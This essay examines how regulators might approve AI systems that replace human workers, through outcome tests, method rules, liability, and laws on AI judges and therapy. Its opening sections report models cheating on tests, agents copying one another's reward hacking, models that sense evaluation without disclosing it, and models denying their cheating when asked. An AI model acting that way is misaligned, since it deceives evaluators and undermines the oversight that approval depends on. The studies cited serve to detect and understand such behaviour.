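Even when a system takes an unseen test without cheating, the result applies only to the version tested. In Gray Swan's results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. The rate fell in this case, but a regulator who approves one version learns little about the next. Small changes are also hard to detect. The interval around the 4.1% figure is 1.2% to 7.8%, so a later update could raise the true rate by half without the test reliably showing it.

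Requiring a new trial for every update would be safest, but it would stop most updates, including ones that fix faults. US medical device law has allowed a compromise since 2022. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan that lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. Changes within the plan then need no new application. This suits a firm that retrains an image reader on more photographs. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a company that swaps in a different language model every few months, since nobody can list in advance what will change.

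Updates and faults also reach every copy of an AI system at once. Suppose wildfire smoke surrounds 500 cars. If people are driving and one driver in 100 misjudges the smoke, about five cars drive into danger. If the same program drives all 500 cars and one software version in 100 has a fault that makes it ignore smoke, the average is still five, but there is a 99% chance that no car drives into the smoke and a 1% chance that all 500 do. The two arrangements would look equally safe in a comparison of average rates, though a fire department can rescue people from five cars far more easily than from 500.

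A clean record is also weaker evidence when every car runs the same software. Millions of miles in clear air repeat the same test of one program and don't show what it does in smoke. But a repair reaches every copy at once, as in Zoox's recall over smoke, whereas human drivers have to learn one at a time.

AI agents that work together can also learn to cheat from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for those with a cheating neighbor and 2% for the others. The tasks encouraged cheating, because the agents knew that any work passing the visible checks would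 count. Even so, an inspector who rejects one bad piece of work can't assume that the rest of the team will stop copying it.

### Would it help to regulate how the system works?

US law bans "defeat devices" like Volkswagen's no matter how clean the car is in the laboratory. This rule about method protects an outcome standard. A regulator could similarly forbid AI systems to behave differently when they detect a test, but that would be much harder to enforce. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the trick into the cars' software as explicit instructions, whereas a trained model usually contains no such instructions for an investigator to find.

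The regulator could instead require the system to explain its reasoning, but the explanation may not match what drives the output. Heidari and colleagues looked for an internal signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and found one in all six models they studied. They then collected 3,000 answers from each model to questions from an honesty test. In every model, at least 93.9% of the answers gave no sign that the model knew it was being tested. The strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers did give a sign, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. The probe used to measure the signal was simple and imperfect, which may explain some of the mismatch, but other evidence also suggests that models' explanations can be unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught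 all five leading models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

An explanation that reveals a shortcut is therefore useful evidence against a system, but one that reveals nothing is weak evidence in its favor.

Examining the model's internal workings may eventually do better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal signals so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a regulator could demand as a condition of approval. But the researchers had created the behavior themselves, so they knew what to look for.

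Limits on what a system can do are easier to check than its reasons. An agent without internet access can't look up the answers online, whatever it was told, and Utah's list of permitted drugs restricts Doctronic's software even if no one understands its reasoning. Such limits are modest method standards. They can't make a system do its job well, but they limit the harm when a test has overstated its ability.

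### People behave for examiners too

Developers can fairly reply that human licensing has the same weaknesses. A driving test is short and predictable, learners practice on the routes the examiner uses, and few people drive as carefully a year later. Psychologists call the tendency to act differently under observation the Hawthorne effect, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, also compares people and AI in this way. If a regulator accepts that people behave differently when tested, it seems unfair to demand proof that an AI never does.

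The reply is right that no test can supply such proof. But a new driver who becomes less careful after the test still has to worry about police, insurers and injury, and each driver becomes careless in a different way. Volkswagen's software reduced emissions controls outside the test in every car that ran it, and for years nobody outside the company noticed.

AI is easier to check than a person in one respect, because a regulator can run the same version thousands of times or replay real cases to see what it would have done. A replay can still look like a test, though. Li and colleagues found that how much a conversation looks like a test depends on which model wrote its earlier replies. Records from ordinary service avoid this problem. Waymo's crash figures come from carrying passengers in traffic, so there was no separate test for its software to recognize, but Waymo could collect them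 only after regulators had let it start.

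## Are there reasons to require the human way even when outcomes are equal?

Suppose an honest test shows that an AI system does a job exactly as safely as the people it would replace. Approval based on equivalent safety would let it take over, but for some jobs many people would still object. Few would want software to send someone to prison, for example, however accurate it was. The reasons for objecting don't depend on measured safety, and most apply only to certain jobs.

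### Should a judge be someone who could stand trial?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, concede that the usual defense of human judgment, that people catch errors machines miss, will weaken as machines improve. They argue instead, on grounds other than accuracy, that people who decide the fate of others in a democracy should be liable to face the same kind of decision themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbor this year could be on trial next year. Software can't stand trial, and the paper suggests that courts will be ready for robot judges when they also have robot defendants.

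Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replied that reversible roles matter because they serve other ends, and that AI judges might serve those ends in other ways. For example, if the aim is to keep punishments within what citizens would accept for themselves, a legislature could cap the sentences software may impose. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, answered that reversible roles make mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

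Whether a machine can show mercy depends on what mercy is. Software could shorten as many sentences as a lenient judge does, for the same sorts of defendants, and that is enough if mercy is just the shorter sentence. If mercy means that someone who might one day need leniency chooses to show it, a machine is ruled out, but only because the definition requires a person. Defendants may still care whether a person chose to be lenient with them.

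The argument that people should be judged by someone who could face the same judgment is strongest for juries, because courts draw jurors from the same public as defendants. It is weaker for a benefits officer who will probably never apply for benefits. It doesn't apply to radiologists or track inspectors, who report facts and don't judge anyone. Airline pilots share their passengers' fate, but that matters mainly because it makes them careful, and their care should already show up in the accident rate.

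If outcomes are equal, this argument only has to give some reason to prefer the human way. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would keep human judgment in some areas even if machines were better by every measure. Suppose juries wrongly convicted three in every 100 innocent defendants and software convicted two. Keeping juries would mean one more wrongful conviction per 100 innocent defendants, and a defender of juries has to say whether that is acceptable.

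### Reasons, a hearing and European law

Someone who is refused a loan or a benefit can reasonably ask for an explanation and a second look. Neither request clearly requires a person to make the original decision. A simple program that rejects every applicant above an income limit can state its exact reason. A language model's explanation may not match what produced its answer, though officials also give reasons that aren't their real ones. The duty to explain therefore rules out some machines for some decisions. The duty to hear people out is harder for software to meet, because an applicant may raise a fact nobody designed the system to consider. Letting applicants appeal to a person would meet this duty.

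Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes roughly this approach by giving people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies however accurate the system is. There are exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Article 22 covers the automated rejection of a job application but not the way a truck warns traffic.

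Green (2022) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the word "solely" lets an organization avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities respond that the employee's involvement must be more than a token gesture. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole by ruling that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A separate bill to amend the GDPR was still before EU lawmakers in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

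Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, is largely a safety measure in the form of a method standard. Its stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

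These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since July 27 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products. Lawmakers wanted technical standards to be ready first, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains.

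### Who answers for a mistake?

When a doctor makes a serious mistake, the patient can sue, and a licensing board can demand an explanation and end the doctor's career. Nobody can do this to a program, but a patient can sue the company that runs it, as long as the company can't sign away its liability. Utah forbade Nolla to do that. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also shifts responsibility to companies. A person in the driver's seat of an authorized vehicle is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives itself, and the company responsible for the vehicle answers to the regulator.

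When an AI replaces a truck driver, holding the company liable replaces most of what the public would lose. US employers are already usually liable for crashes their drivers cause at work, and a company has more money than a driver to pay damages. Required insurance would cover damages if a start-up went bankrupt.

Discipline is harder to replace. A medical board can strike off one doctor while the others keep working, but a regulator that suspends software used across a state stops the service for every patient at once, and may hesitate to do so if clinics have already laid off their staff. If a hundred engineers at a company each make a small honest misjudgment, there may also be nobody to punish. US courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison over the emissions fraud, but both had knowingly taken part in a deception. Having nobody to hold responsible matters most in jobs that include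 the power to use force or lock people up, such as policing, where the public has a strong claim to a named person who must justify what they did.

Keeping a person in the process can also weaken accountability. Green describes the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong face. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers, as did the police chief, who had chosen the technology and admitted it was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The people who build or choose a machine can conveniently blame its errors on an employee who approves its output but had no say in choosing it.

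### Illinois restricts AI in therapy

Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Illinois's law, which took effect in August 2025, is a strict method standard. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, only a licensed professional may offer therapy to the public. The professional may use AI for scheduling, billing, notes and finding referrals, and needs the client's specific written consent if the AI records or transcribes sessions. The professional may not let AI:

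- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- produce treatment plans that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

The state can fine violators up to $10,000 each time. The law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

IDFPR's *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the state's licensing department, describes the law as a way to protect patients, especially children, from "unregulated and unqualified AI products" and to protect the jobs of thousands of providers. The release cites a news report of a chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional recovering addict.

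That advice was dangerous, but the danger is an argument about outcomes. A state worried about unregulated and unqualified products could regulate them and set a qualifying test, which a chatbot that recommended drugs to addicts would fail. Illinois's law has no equivalency clause, so a product that matched licensed therapists in a good trial would still be illegal.

Supporters could instead argue that therapy consists partly of being understood by another person, so two services with equal symptom scores still wouldn't be equal. This seems true for many patients, and it supports a right to choose a human therapist and to know when one is talking to a machine. It doesn't obviously support denying AI therapy to an adult who wants it. Utah required disclosure in 2025, along with advertising limits and privacy protections, and Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement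 Remain*, prefers that model. Disclosure can change people's choices. Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes an article by Gilly that cites research on AI that records medical visits. Consent fell from 81.6% to 55.3% when patients learned what the tool was, where the audio went and which companies were involved.

Rinehart also objects that the law mixes safety with economic protectionism and that its scope is unclear. Ash, an app marketed as AI built for therapy, stopped serving Illinois, while ChatGPT, which many people also use for therapy, isn't marketed that way. The ban may push people from specialized products to general ones. Neil Parikh, whose company makes Ash, told Cities 92.9 that some people have to drive two hours to reach a therapist. Parikh has a commercial interest, but for someone with no therapist, the alternative to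 AI may indeed be no help at all, as it often was for the diabetic patients whom IDx-DR screened.

Gilly objects that the law's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the consent rules bind a psychiatric nurse but not a psychiatrist. A rule based on the patient's interest in a human therapist would hardly make that distinction.

The courts may limit such laws. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in a Colorado case that a law regulating talk therapy by the counselor's viewpoint must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Illinois's law restricts who may provide therapy rather than what views they express, so the ruling doesn't settle whether that law is constitutional. But Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation*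 (2026) reports new doubt about licensing boards' power over professionals whose work is speech. If boards lose some of that power, human therapists will be less accountable, which would weaken the case for requiring them.

### Safety rules that protect jobs

A rule that requires a person also protects that person's job, so a union has a reason to defend the rule whether or not it improves safety. The union may still be right about safety. Unions representing FAA certification staff warned about self-regulation before the 737 MAX crashes, but pilots' fears about losing the flight engineer mostly didn't come true. The safety claim therefore needs evidence, such as how many cracked joints the second weekly track inspection finds.

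Protecting employment is also a legitimate aim, but it calls for different tools. Diesel locomotives had no coal to shovel, yet US railroads employed firemen on them for decades under union agreements. The union argued that a second person in the cab made trains safer. In 1963 an arbitration board created by Congress let the railroads eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Firemen with long service kept their jobs, and the positions disappeared as they left. That arrangement protected existing workers, whereas a permanent rule requiring a fireman would also have protected people not yet hired, at the expense of everyone who paid for freight.

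The law can treat safety and protecting jobs as separate aims. US rail waivers must be both consistent with safety and in the public interest, so a regulator can openly weigh track inspectors' jobs as a matter of public interest. The legal test for truck exemptions covers only safety, which encourages opponents to present every objection as one about safety. The employment argument applies to any occupation with many workers and doesn't depend on how the task is done.

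### Keeping people able to take over

Someone has to do the work when an automated system fails, and people lose skills they don't use. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away routine practice and leaves people to handle the hardest situations. Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence of this in 2025 from four Polish endoscopy centers. Before the centers introduced AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

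The argument from resilience is still about outcomes, but ones that average rates don't show, such as a fault that stops every copy of a program on the same day. How much human skill a regulator should preserve depends on how quickly a failure would cause harm. An airliner needs someone who can take over immediately. A screening program can wait days or weeks, and if a robotaxi fleet parks itself safely, most passengers can find another ride.

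People can stay in practice without handling every case. Suppose software reads 100,000 mammograms a year. At the US minimum of 960 readings every two years, 20 radiologists could stay qualified by reading 9,600 a year, about a tenth of the total. If the software failed, each would have to read roughly 96 mammograms a week, which is manageable. Having radiologists approve the software's answers would preserve much less of their reading skill, because approving is a different skill.

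### Can people do the checking?

Many of these arguments lead to the same compromise, in which the machine does the work and a person approves it. Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded that under all three approaches, people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them.

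Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct at three times the true rate. US judges often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, which puts more people in jail and, in several studies, leads to harsher treatment of Black defendants. Training and instructions to verify don't eliminate over-reliance, and explanations can increase people's trust in wrong answers. Green's evidence has exceptions, including child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and it mostly predates language models. Newer experiments have had mixed results.

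| Experiment | What people reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with supposed AI suggestions, 12 of them wrong | When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced |
| Biro and colleagues (2025) | 20 primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four containing planted errors | For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix it adequately |
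| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | People checked the work of AI agents in three studies | They missed small but important errors; a new display made them faster and more confident but not more accurate |
| *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* | Reviewers checked debt cases against legal requirements, with and without an AI assistant | Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and review time fell by over 25% |

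*Augmentation or erosion* describes the mammogram experiment. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and epocrates describe the one on patient messages. The third row comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), and the last from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Default judgments are rulings against people who never answered a lawsuit.

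The last result doesn't contradict the others. Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 80 cases in 100 right, and an AI gets 95. When they work together, the reviewer accepts 95% of the AI's correct answers and fixes a quarter of its wrong ones, so they get between 91 and 92 right. That is much better than the reviewer alone but worse than the AI alone. Oversight rules are based on the assumption that adding a person improves on the AI's results, and comparing people with and without AI help can't test that.

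Reviewers seem to do better when they know the facts independently. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor correcting a note was usually in the room with the patient, whereas a doctor approving a drafted message may be seeing the question for the first time. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the radiologists had the mammograms in front of them and still followed bad advice.

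Laboratory results may not carry over to real work, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments use artificial tasks. Real errors are rarer than the planted ones, which made up more than a fifth of the patient messages, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. On the other hand, a doctor who knows the patient has more information to help catch them.

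Green's objection most weakens the case for requiring a person when that person is there for safety, as under Article 14 or in Utah's physician review. If an AI makes ten dangerous errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 30% of them, seven remain. The objection weakens the case for juries less, because jurors hear the evidence and decide for themselves. But a judge who usually signs the sentence that software recommends isn't doing the judging, even though that judge could stand trial like anyone else.

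Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval before starting. Agencies could get that evidence by testing reviewers with planted errors. Some airport X-ray machines test screeners this way, inserting images of fictional weapons into pictures of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. A regulator could require similar tests of any human reviewer on whom an approval depends. If a reviewer caught 30 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would be roughly 22 to 40%, which is precise enough to decide whether the review should count as a safeguard.
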